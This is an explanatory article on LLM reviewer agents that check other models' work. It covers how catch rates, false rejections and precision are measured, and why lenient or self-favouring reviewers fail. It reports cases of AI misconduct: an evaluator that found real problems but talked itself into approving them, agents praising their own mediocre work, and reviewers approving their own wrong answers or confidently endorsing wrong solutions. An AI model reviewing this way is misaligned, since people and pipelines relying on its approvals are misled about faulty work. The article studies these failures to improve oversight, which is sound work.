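# Reviewer agents in LLM pipelines: how to design a critic that finds faults instead of approving by default

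## What is a reviewer agent, and how is its work measured?

A reviewer agent is a large language model (LLM) that checks another model's work before a person or program accepts it. The work might be a software change, a mathematical proof, a written report, or the end state of a long task in which a model has run commands and edited files. The model that produces the work is the author. Papers also call it the generator, executor or actor, and they call the reviewer a critic, verifier, evaluator or judge. Each problem the reviewer reports is a finding, and the reviewer's overall decision (approve, approve with comments, or reject) is the verdict.

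### The review loop

The author works until it declares the task finished. The reviewer then examines the result and returns its findings and a verdict. If the reviewer rejects the work, the findings go back to the author, which revises and resubmits. The loop ends when the reviewer approves or the run reaches a fixed number of rounds.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, built such loops for coding agents, which are models that work through a command line. Their reviewer starts with an empty conversation. It receives the task description, the author's changes and, in some versions, a log of everything the author did. It can run commands in the author's workspace but is told never to alter the work. It ends by producing a structured record containing a yes or no on whether the task is done, a message for the author, and a checklist that pairs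 each requirement with the evidence for or against it.

One task was to write a search pattern that picks dates out of log lines containing an internet address. The author, the model MiniMax-M2.5, tested its pattern and declared success. The reviewer tried a line in which the date came before the address, got no match, and rejected the work, which met seven of the eight checks. After about a dozen more turns, the author's pattern passed the benchmark's automatic grader. The same model failed the task without a reviewer.

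The stopping rule matters because a run that reaches its round limit, whatever that limit is, can deliver work that no reviewer approved. In the standard design of Zhang and colleagues, an objection sends the work back once, and the system accepts whatever the author delivers next without another review. Other settings allowed up to four rounds.

### Early history

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to criticise summaries. They separated three tasks: judging whether an answer has flaws (yes or no), writing a critique of it, and rewriting it. People shown the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. In *Self-Refine*, by Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), one model wrote an answer, criticised it and revised it for up to four rounds, without human involvement. Results improved by about 20 points on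 average over seven tasks, but hardly at all in mathematics, where ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) extended the loop to agents. An Actor does the work, an Evaluator scores it, and a Self-Reflection model turns the score into written advice for the next attempt. In 2024 OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model trained to point out bugs in code, and by 2026 reviewers were in common use. Anthropic says in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that it runs one on nearly every internal code change, and that the share of changes receiving substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%.

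### Kinds of reviewer

Unlike two other automatic checks, the test suite and the judge, a reviewer gives the author an explanation they can use. A test suite runs the code and returns pass or fail. A judge, in the narrow sense, returns a score or a yes or no, usually against a written rubric. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the trade-off between them. Checks written in code are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can fail a valid answer that takes an unexpected form. Model-based graders can handle open-ended work, but they vary from run to run and need calibration against people. Writing a useful explanation is a separate skill from scoring. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, the models' written critiques lagged behind their yes-or-no judgements, and the gap did not clearly narrow as the models grew.

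In practice the categories overlap. The reviewer in the log-line example ran its own tests, and many studies of "reviewers" collect only a verdict. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) used three prompts on the same programs. In the shortest, they asked the model only whether the code met the requirement. In the second they also asked for a reason, and in the longest they asked for a reason and corrected code. With the shortest prompt the model acts as a judge, so the results may not apply to a reviewer that must also explain its verdict.

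Reviewers also differ in their power over the work. A gate can block it, whereas an adviser comments and leaves the decision to somebody else. Anthropic's code reviewer is an adviser. It comments on pull requests (proposed changes waiting to be merged into a shared codebase), and according to Anthropic's documentation its findings "don't approve or block your PR". GitHub's Copilot reviewer also began as an adviser, and by default its reviews still don't count toward required approvals. Since September 2026, however, administrators have been able to let it approve changes (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). GitHub's documentation includes an example of a gate with the threshold "Warning and above", which blocks a merge for an error or a warning but not for a note.

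The same mistake has different consequences in the two roles. If an adviser misses a fault, a human reviewer may still catch it, but a gate's approval may be the last check. A gate's false alarm also holds up sound work, while an adviser's only takes a few minutes to read. The "completion gate" described by Zhang and colleagues has no separate reviewer. When the author tries to finish, an automatic message makes it go back over its own work.

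Finally, reviewers differ in how much they share with the author. The simplest option is to ask the model, in the same conversation, to check what it has just written. Its context, the text it processes when it produces an answer, then still includes everything that led to the work, such as the instructions, the false starts, and the reasons for each choice. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, proposed giving the same model only the finished piece in a new session, in the hope that it will be less likely to defend its earlier reasoning if that reasoning is not in its context. A third option is to give the work to a different model.

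Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, names two properties that distinguish these options. A reviewer has context independence if it has no access to the conversation G that produced the work, so its findings follow the distribution P(findings | work) instead of P(findings | work, G). It has model independence if it is a different model from the one that produced the work, typically from another developer. Self-review in the same session has neither property, and self-review in a fresh session has only context independence. Review by another model normally has both, because the other model rarely receives the conversation.

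Neither kind of independence guarantees that author and reviewer make different mistakes. A different model usually differs in ability too, so if a stronger model finds more faults, the gain may come from its ability rather than its independence. A fresh reviewer that doesn't receive the original request can check whether the work is coherent and factually correct, but has little basis for noticing that the author skipped something the user wanted. Models are known to be poor at correcting their own reasoning without outside feedback, which is one reason for interest in more independent reviewers.

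### Catch rate, false rejections and precision

In an invented example, an author produces 100 outputs, 80 sound and 20 faulty, and a reviewer gives a verdict on each.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Sound outputs | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

The **catch rate** is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer rejects, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The **false-rejection rate** is the share of sound outputs that it rejects, here 8 of 80, or 10%. **Precision** is the share of reported findings that are real problems. If each rejection rests on one finding, and the reviewer named the true fault in each of the 15 faulty outputs it rejected, precision is 15 of 23, or 65%. Leniency is a reviewer's tendency to approve faulty work, so a lenient reviewer has a low catch rate.

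Precision depends on the author as well as the reviewer. If a share f of outputs is faulty, the catch rate is c and the false-rejection rate is r, then under the same assumptions

precision = f·c / (f·c + (1 − f)·r).

Suppose the author improves until only 4 outputs in 100 are faulty, and the reviewer doesn't change. The reviewer now rejects 3 faulty outputs and nine or ten sound ones, so its precision falls below 25%. A benchmark in which half the items are faulty will therefore overstate a reviewer's precision on a good author's outputs.

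The same effect appears with measured error rates. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six models review short Python and Java programs. When the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix, the models accepted 0.8% of buggy programs and rejected 5.9% of correct ones. Both rates are low, but among 100 submissions with 10 buggy programs, they would produce about 9.9 justified rejections and 5.3 unjustified ones, so a little over a third of the rejections would be false alarms.

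Verdicts and findings should be counted separately, because one output can contain several faults. In the *Cross-Context Review* experiment, each piece of work had five planted errors. The fresh-session reviewer reported an average of 4.5 findings per piece, of which 1.4 matched a planted error, so its precision was about 31% and its recall (the share of planted errors found) was 27%. If it had rejected every piece in which it found a real error, its catch rate would have looked much higher than its recall. The method also counts a finding as false if it matches no planted error, even when it identifies a real flaw. Song has no raw model output for these reviews, so the figures are more useful as an illustration than as an estimate.

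A reviewer can also correctly reject faulty work but give the wrong reason. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 models matched pairs of correct and buggy circuit descriptions, one description at a time, and then checked the explanations behind the correct rejections. Overall, 94% of these explanations named the real defect. But Llama 3.3 70B, which flagged 74% of the buggy descriptions, explained the actual bug in only 41% of them. An author that followed its other explanations would try to fix something that wasn't broken.

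Other terms describe what happens after the review. Uptake is how often the author changes the work in response to a finding. A revision is a repair if it makes wrong work right, damage if it makes right work wrong, and a miscorrection if it replaces one error with another. A reviewer with a high catch rate can still contribute little if uptake is low or most revisions are miscorrections.

All of these rates depend on correct labels for which work is sound and which is faulty, and benchmark labels are sometimes wrong. Mahmud found six supposedly buggy circuits that were in fact equivalent to the correct version and failed only because of quirks of the simulator. Before they were removed, those six made up half of all the "missed bugs". Farrag found that the released checking code for one popular set of programming problems never ran its own tests. As a result, some faulty programs were labelled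 correct, and rejecting them counted as a false alarm. Reviewers given the explain-and-fix prompt rejected 20.3% of the programs labelled correct under the original scoring, but only 5.9% on the audited programs with corrected labels.

### Which class is "positive"?

Papers often report a reviewer's results as true and false positives, but they disagree about what a positive is. Mahmud counts buggy work as positive, as a medical test does with disease, while Jin and Chen count correct work as positive. A "false positive" is therefore a sound output rejected under Mahmud's convention and a faulty output accepted under Jin and Chen's.

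Like Jin and Chen, two other works treat valid work as the positive class. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports true positive and true negative rates, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the terms sensitivity and specificity for the same rates.

| Source | "Positive" means | Catch rate | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmud | faulty | 1 − false acceptance rate | false rejection rate |
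| Jin and Chen | sound | 1 − false positive rate | false negative rate |
| Jain and colleagues | sound | true negative rate | 1 − true positive rate |
| *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* | sound | specificity | 1 − sensitivity |

The safest way to translate a reported rate is to look at its denominator and ignore the words "positive" and "negative". A rate computed over faulty work is either the catch rate or the share of faults missed. A rate computed over sound work is either the false-rejection rate or the share of sound work accepted.

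Jain and colleagues, for example, had 14 models check feedback that other models had written on students' programs. Most of the checkers had a true positive rate above 96% and a true negative rate below 25%. On the 100 outputs above, a reviewer with those rates would wrongly reject at most 3 of the 80 sound outputs and catch fewer than 5 of the 20 faulty ones. The paper's "precision" figures, between 86.5% and 95.4%, are the share of all the written feedback that was valid. They don't measure the quality of the checkers, and would be the same if nobody had reviewed the feedback.

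## Why is a reviewer that approves everything worthless?

A reviewer that approves everything has a catch rate and a false-rejection rate of zero. If 20 in 100 outputs are faulty before the review, 20 in 100 are faulty after it, because the reviewer approves them all. Anyone who already knows the author's usual error rate learns nothing from the verdict.

### Bayes' rule applied to an approval

Few reviewers approve literally everything, so the general case is more useful. As before, f is the share of outputs that are faulty, c the catch rate and r the false-rejection rate. The reviewer approves a faulty output with probability 1 − c and a sound one with probability 1 − r. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an approved output is faulty is

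P(faulty | approved) = f·(1 − c) / [f·(1 − c) + (1 − f)·(1 − r)].

If c and r are both zero, the right-hand side reduces to f. It also reduces to f whenever c equals r, provided the reviewer approves something. A reviewer that rejected 30% of outputs at random would have c = r = 30%, and its approvals would be equally uninformative. Approved work is less likely to be faulty than unreviewed work only if the catch rate exceeds the false-rejection rate, and it is more likely to be faulty if the catch rate is lower.

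For 100 outputs of which 20 are faulty, the formula gives:

| Reviewer | Faulty outputs approved | Sound outputs approved | Faults among approved work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Catches 25%, falsely rejects 4% | 15 | 76.8 | 16.3% |
| Catches 85%, falsely rejects 5% | 3 | 76 | 3.8% |

The lenient reviewer in the middle row has rates close to some that researchers have measured. About 61% of its rejections are justified, so they are still useful, but its approvals are hardly better than no review.

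In medical testing, the difference c − r is called Youden's J. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for choosing between model judges. A value of 1 means the reviewer separates faulty from sound work perfectly, 0 means it does no better than guessing, and a negative value means its verdicts are systematically the wrong way round. The lenient reviewer above scores 0.21 and the stricter one 0.80.

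*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) shows why a reviewer's catch rate and false rejection rate both matter. On retail tasks, an automatic verifier rejected 83 of 137 invalid results and 16 of 92 correct ones, so the share of invalid results fell from 60% before the check to 42% among those that passed. On airline tasks, the same kind of verifier had the same catch rate, 61%, but it also rejected 7 of 17 correct results, and the share of invalid results fell only from 71% to 62%. The airline sample is small (58 runs), but in any sample, false rejections leave fewer correct results among those approved, which makes each approval less reliable.

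This argument covers only the verdict. A reviewer that always approves but attaches accurate comments can still help an author that acts on them.

### Why plain accuracy hides the problem

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. In the human-labelled feedback that Jain and colleagues used to test model checkers, about 7.5% of the items were invalid. A reviewer that approved every item would therefore have been right 92.5% of the time, and would have outscored real checkers that did catch faults:

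| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Accuracy | c − r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 92.5% | 0 |
| Checker at the limits within which most models fell | 25% | 4% | 90.7% | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.5% | 16.2% | 81.5% | 0.37 |

Each reviewer's accuracy follows from its catch rate c, its false-rejection rate r and the share of faulty items f, which is 7.5% here. Ranking the three reviewers by accuracy gives exactly the reverse of their ranking by c − r. A reviewer is more accurate than constant approval only if f·c is greater than (1 − f)·r, meaning more than half of its rejections are justified. With 7.5% of items faulty, its catch rate must be over twelve times its false-rejection rate, and Gemini's was about three times.

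Collot and colleagues describe a similar case from safety testing, in which 83 of 1,000 responses broke a policy. One judge caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the acceptable responses. A second judge caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. The second judge is more accurate, at 90% against 85%, although its J is lower. A judge that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 91.7%, higher than either.

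They prefer J because, when a judge compares two models, the measured difference in violation rates is on average J times the true difference. A judge with J = 0 would therefore report the same rate for every model. For reporting, they suggest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items judged correctly and the share of sound items judged correctly. A reviewer that approves everything scores 50% on it, whatever the share of faulty work.

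Raw agreement with human graders has the same weakness as accuracy. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had models grade trivia answers and found that nearly all of them agreed with people on a high percentage of answers. Llama-3 8B agreed on more than 80% but scored only 59 out of 100 on Scott's pi, which discounts agreement expected by chance. Thakur and colleagues recommend reporting both measures. Collot and colleagues object that chance-corrected measures also shift with the share of faulty items.

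### The expected gain from a review

An informative verdict is still only useful if something good follows from it. In a loop where each rejection leads to one revision, the expected gain per output is

gain = f·c·p − (1 − f)·r·d − k.

Here p is the repair rate, the share of caught faults that the revision fixes, and d is the damage rate, the share of wrongly rejected sound outputs that the revision breaks. The last term, k, is the cost of the review and any revision, in the same units as the value of one more correct output. For a reviewer that approves everything, c and r are zero, so both products are zero and the gain is −k.

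*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) gives the same accounting without the cost term. Its correction rate corresponds to c·p and its corruption rate to r·d. Splitting each rate into its two factors is useful because a low corruption rate can come from either a careful reviewer or an author that ignores bad advice.

All the counts here come from an experiment by Tanveer (2026) in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*. The author model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Three reviewers then judged the same answers, and the author model revised each rejected answer once.

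| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Of these, repaired | Right answers rejected | Of these, damaged | Change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 12 | 1 of 52 | 0 | +12 |
| Same model as the author | 41 of 48 | 9 | 18 of 52 | 3 | +6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 |

For gpt-oss-20b the first term is 0.48 × 0.56 × 0.44, or 12 extra right answers per 100. Self-review caught more errors but gained less, and its net gain of six answers on 100 problems is not statistically significant. That gain also depended on the author model leaving 15 of the 18 wrongly rejected answers unchanged. The three it changed all became wrong. If all 18 had become wrong (a damage rate of 100%), the same reviews would have produced a net loss of nine answers.

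The weakest reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B, came close to constant approval. It changed no final answers, yet average use rose from 668 to 1,353 tokens (the units of text that models process) per problem. Its approvals could still look like real reviews. It approved one solution with a final answer of 6, where the reference answer was 133, by confidently restating the steps and calling them correct. This is a small, single-author pilot, and the reviewer's behaviour depended on the prompt. Given longer inputs, it returned mostly empty text. Tanveer counted empty reviews as approvals, as a pipeline with a careless default would.

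### When people relax because a review took place

A reviewer that approves everything costs more than k if someone downstream checks less carefully because of it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, and another had only an explanation from a second AI. The researchers had prompted this second AI to justify every answer, but they told the group that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not.

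People who saw the explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, against 71.5% in the group with the article. They decided faster, trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, and caught significantly fewer errors. The reported averages imply that they caught about 40% of the wrong answers, against about 74% for the article group. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, which is another example of the accuracy trap. Not having the article can't fully explain the higher acceptance rate, because a third group, which saw only three retrieved passages, accepted 64.7%.

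A good first check can also make the second one worse. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects on circuit boards. For some of them, a robot had already marked nearly all the defects. These students found an average of 3.3 of the five defects the robot missed, while students working alone found 4.2. Both groups searched almost the whole surface of each board, so the researchers suspect that the students with the robot paid less attention to what they were looking at.

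At those rates, a person working alone would miss about 3 of the 20 faults in the 100 outputs. A person who relaxed to the same extent after a reviewer approved everything would miss about 7. To bring that number back down to about 3, a reviewer would have to catch roughly 53% of the faults, assuming that the person is equally good at finding the faults that remain.

Relaxation doesn't always cancel the benefit of a second check, though. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) found that when two people inspected in sequence, the second searched for less time if the first one's marks were visible. The pairs still found more targets than people working alone. When the marks were hidden, the second inspector showed no sign of reduced effort. But the first inspectors in that study were actually inspecting, so their work could make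 up for some of the second inspectors' loss of attention.

Evidence from software teams is less direct. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 46% of developers worried that overreliance on AI leads to shallower review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in their earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The agents' code may also have improved during that period, which would justify some of the change.

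Models can also miss faults after a false assurance. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models code to audit along with notes from an analysis tool. False notes that a safety check was present lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes. False notes that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, apparently because the models looked for the check and found it. A reviewer's empty approval might similarly lead the next model in a pipeline to miss faults, although Liu and Gao tested specific claims about code rather than general verdicts.

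### Constant rejection, and the case for approving sound work

A reviewer that rejects everything is equally uninformative. Its catch rate is 100%, but so is its false-rejection rate, and the chance that a rejected output is faulty is still f. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that models write to check the work of agents. Of the 222 programs in one batch, between 68 and 75, depending on the condition, rejected all the work they received. They produced over 93% of the batch's false rejections. The benchmark's main score gives them zero, as it does any program that always gives the same verdict.

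The two constant reviewers affect the final work differently. A reviewer that rejects everything (c = r = 1) sends all work back for revision, and the expected gain is f·p − (1 − f)·d − k. That can help if the author is good at finding its own mistakes, but an automatic message can trigger the same revisions without a reviewer.

If 95% of an author's outputs are sound and nothing else is known about a particular output, approving it is the right bet and will be correct 19 times in 20. But the author's track record already justifies that bet, so a team that wants to make it can leave out the reviewer and save the cost of running it.

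The objection is stronger against a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. Reitich calculates that when 95% of answers are already right, accuracy improves only if the share of wrong answers corrected is more than 19 times the share of right answers spoiled. If more than one in 19 right answers are spoiled, accuracy falls even if every wrong answer is corrected. He reanalyses a published test in which GPT-4 got 191 of 200 arithmetic word problems right, but only 183 after reviewing its own answers. The review had nine wrong answers to correct and must have spoiled at least eight right ones.

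A reviewer can damage correct work at nearly the rate it repairs faults. In a test on financial questions, *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) found that a generic verification step recovered 8.1% of the requirements that the first draft had missed and damaged 6.7% of those it had met. At those rates, verification improves the answer overall only if the draft misses more than about 45% of its requirements. A more selective system, which probed each draft and sent about half for repair, recovered 14.6% and damaged 2.1%. Its break-even point is about 13%, before counting the cost of the calls. For a very reliable author, the best choice may therefore be a reviewer with an extremely low false-rejection rate, or no reviewer.

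High approval rates are therefore normal with a good author, and they are little help in judging the reviewer. If 5% of outputs are faulty, a perfect reviewer approves 95% of them. The lenient reviewer from the first table, which catches only a quarter of faults, approves 94.95%. Almost 4% of the work it approves is faulty, compared with none for the perfect reviewer. Telling the two apart requires testing them on outputs already known to be faulty.

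## How often do model reviewers approve bad work, and why?

How often model reviewers approve bad work varies greatly with the kind of work. Recent models approve about one in a hundred buggy short programs, but some models released earlier in 2026 approve six in ten invalid mathematical proofs.

### Feedback on student programs

Jain and colleagues had 14 models each write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs, which high-school students had written for 69 assignments. The same 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. A judge had to work out what the student intended, what the code did instead, and whether the feedback got both the diagnosis and the fix right. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, about 6,000 items, and found 453 invalid. Of these, 91 referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

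Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid items but caught under 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught more of the invalid items (53.5%) but accepted fewer of the valid ones (83.8%). A majority vote of all 14 judges caught 19.2% of the invalid items. These rates may not hold for current reviewers, because the newest judges date from 2025 and the labelled feedback came from older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

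### Mathematical proofs

Proofs allow a finer measurement because experts can label every step. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent mathematical olympiads. Mathematicians graded all 1,860 steps and marked 780 as faulty. A step counted as faulty if it contained an error, relied on an earlier error, or used a theorem without meeting its conditions. Twenty-nine models then graded the same steps. In the table, a model counts as rejecting a solution if it marked any step as faulty.

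| Reviewer | Faulty steps caught | Correct steps rejected | Faulty solutions caught | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 5.6% | 93.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 11.9% | 90.5% | 19.0% |
| o3 | 62.3% | 4.9% | 75.9% | 9.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.7% | 5.5% | 79.7% | 11.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7% | 2.5% | 58.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.1% | 1.8% | 20.3% | 2.4% |
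| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.1% | 1.6% | 16.5% | 2.4% |

The weakest reviewers came close to approving everything. But the step figures count a step as faulty even when it follows logically from an earlier mistake, so a reviewer that finds the original mistake but accepts its consequences loses credit several times. The figures for whole solutions avoid this problem, but only 42 of the solutions were fully correct, so the last column is imprecise. Locating the fault was harder than detecting that there was one. When asked for the first faulty step, GPT-5 named it in 63% of the faulty solutions and Llama in 1%.

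To see what the reviewers missed, Pandit and colleagues read the output of Seed-OSS-36B, a ByteDance model that caught 37% of the faulty steps. The model often accepted claims that the proof had only partly justified. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general identity but proved it only at a single point. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 argued by cases but left one out. Seed-OSS-36B marked both steps correct.

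Newer models still miss many errors of this kind. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts label 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. The experts separated fatal errors, which break the argument, from slips that a small correction would fix. The last column of the table counts a catch only if the reviewer's explanation also matched the experts' analysis.

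| Reviewer | Invalid proofs caught | Valid proofs rejected | Caught with a sound explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 73.3% | 21.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 21.9% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 33.1% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 6.0% | 39.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.7% | 4.8% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 3.6% | 35.0% |

These proofs are harder to judge than a random sample, because Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which another model's repeated checks had disagreed and dropped the easy ones.

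gpt-oss-120b, which appears in both tables, caught 80% of the faulty olympiad solutions but 39% of the invalid proofs in the newer collection. The two benchmarks differ in their proofs, labelling rules and selection, and the olympiad experiment required the reviewer to give a verdict on every step. A model's catch rate on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its catch rate elsewhere.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared three prompts and found that the one that takes the reviewer through the proof step by step made models reject more correct proofs. Under all three prompts, smaller open models accepted flawed proofs more often than frontier models did.

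### Work on which reviewers are too strict

On short programs, model reviewers reject correct code more often than they accept buggy code. Farrag tested six late-2026 models, which accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs when asked only for a verdict. Their false-rejection rates varied much more. With a prompt that asked for an explanation and a fix, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 5% of the programs labelled correct and GPT-6 Luna rejected 27%, although some of those programs turned out to have real defects.

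Older models were also strict with short programs. In the original experiment by Jin and Chen, five models given the shortest prompt accepted an average of 11.5% of buggy programs and rejected 41.9% of those labelled correct. Errors in the labels inflate the rejection rate.

Programs that models write to check agents' work also err toward rejection. Across the 19 models in *VerifierBench*, these checkers rejected 79% to 96% of invalid results but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. Every model, including the top-ranked GPT-6 Astra, was better at rejecting invalid results than at accepting valid ones.

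*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifiers that score answers during model training, concludes that model-based verifiers lean towards accepting. One exception it reports is AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

A reviewer can test a short function with a precise requirement by tracing an input and comparing the output with the requirement. A gap in a proof is harder to notice because the reviewer has to see that something is missing. This may explain much of the difference in results between code and proofs, but the studies also used different models and prompts.

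### The reviewer in Anthropic's application builder

In March 2026 Anthropic published a developer's account of a system that builds whole applications from a short request. The account describes how the system's lenient reviewer behaved and what made it stricter.

The system had three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. The author, called the generator, built the application one feature at a time in stages called sprints. The reviewer, called the evaluator, operated the running application through Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, and tested the interface, server and database.

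Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal. They exchanged files until they agreed on a contract that defined "done", and the generator wrote no code before then. The contract for one sprint, which covered a level editor for games, had 27 criteria. After each sprint, the evaluator graded the result on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score fell below its threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received detailed feedback.

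The developer separated the two roles because agents tended to praise their own work, even when a person could see it was mediocre. Separation alone didn't make the reviewer strict. In early runs, the reviewer found real problems, but would then "talk itself into deciding they weren't a big deal" and approve the work. It also tested superficially and neglected edge cases, so it missed subtler bugs.

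To correct this, the developer read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and changed the prompt to address them. After several rounds the grading seemed reasonable, but the evaluator still missed small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features. The account gives no catch rates from before and after the tuning, and one person judged the grading throughout.

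The developer also compared the full system with a single agent, asking each to build a retro game maker. The single agent's version looked plausible, but the game characters didn't respond to input. The three agents produced a game that worked, at more than 20 times the cost. The planner had also expanded the request into 16 features, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

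With a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, the developer removed the sprints and moved the review to the end of the build. The evaluator found that users of a music-production program couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. But the developer judged the evaluator an unnecessary expense for work the newer model could do reliably by itself.

### Missing a fault and excusing one

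The evaluator's early approvals had two causes. It missed some faults because it didn't test thoroughly, and it excused others that it had found. A stricter standard can fix only the second problem.

Reviewers probably approve many bad proofs because they can't find the error. In the olympiad experiment, catch rates fell roughly in line with the models' own ability to solve hard problems. Kong and colleagues tested models on both proof-writing and reviewing with the same 31 doctoral problems, and found a correlation of 0.78 between a model's proof-writing score and its catch rate. More reasoning effort also helps. When Pandit and colleagues raised it from low to high for gpt-oss-120B, the model's score for telling faulty steps from correct ones rose from 61 to 75 out of 100.

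A model's skill at writing proofs only partly explains how well it reviews them. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro at writing undergraduate proofs (59 against 54) but caught only about half as many invalid ones. GPT-5.5 made structural errors, such as leaving an argument incomplete, in just 2 of its own 94 failed proofs, but it accepted 25 proofs by other models with such errors.

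Reviewers also apply different standards to the faults they find. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly all because it treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a weaker model, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones, while GPT-5.5 accepted 112.

### Trained agreeableness

One proposed cause of leniency is that developers train models to be agreeable assistants, and the models stay agreeable when they review. Jain and colleagues call the pattern they measured "agreeableness bias", but that name only describes the verdicts and doesn't establish their cause.

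There is good evidence that reviewers defer to the answer they are shown. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026), Qwen3-8B solved 254 mathematics problems that Ministral-8B got wrong. Qwen kept 253 of its 254 answers when it reviewed them, but reached the right answer in only 157 cases when it reviewed Ministral's wrong answers to the same problems. Qwen had been able to solve all of them, so lack of ability can't easily explain the other 97.

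The mix of valid and invalid examples in the training data also affects how lenient a reviewer becomes. Kong and colleagues trained a proof reviewer and then added difficult examples, most of them invalid. The reviewer then caught 80% of invalid proofs, up from 72%, but accepted 57% of valid ones, down from 66%. After they added correct proofs to the training data, it accepted 81% of valid proofs and caught 77% of invalid ones.

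Neither result shows that ordinary assistant training causes leniency. A direct test would compare the same model's reviews before and after that training. General agreeableness also does not easily explain why reviewers reject many correct short programs, although a model could be deferential in one setting and overcritical in another.

### Preference for a model's own output

Some models approve their own errors more readily than other models' errors. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small open models that answer questions about medical images. When the models reviewed their own answers in a fresh context, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average. Each model then reviewed wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. A model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own,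 after adjusting for how lenient each reviewer was and how convincing each model's errors were.

The models may approve their own wrong answers because they repeat the same mistakes, rather than because they favour their own work. When they answered the questions again without seeing the first answer, they made the same or a compatible error in 79% of cases. A model that misreads an image twice will approve its first answer even if the author's name is hidden or the review starts in a new conversation. In a loop with five rounds of review and revision, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up both wrong and approved.

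Differences between the models being reviewed can also look like self-preference. In the olympiad experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of errors in its own solutions. But GPT-5 also caught the smallest share in Gemini's solutions, which suggests that Gemini's errors were harder to spot.

Epoch AI, a research group, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that recent models preferred their own output to better human work. Because the alternative was written by people, this result could reflect a preference for model-written text in general.

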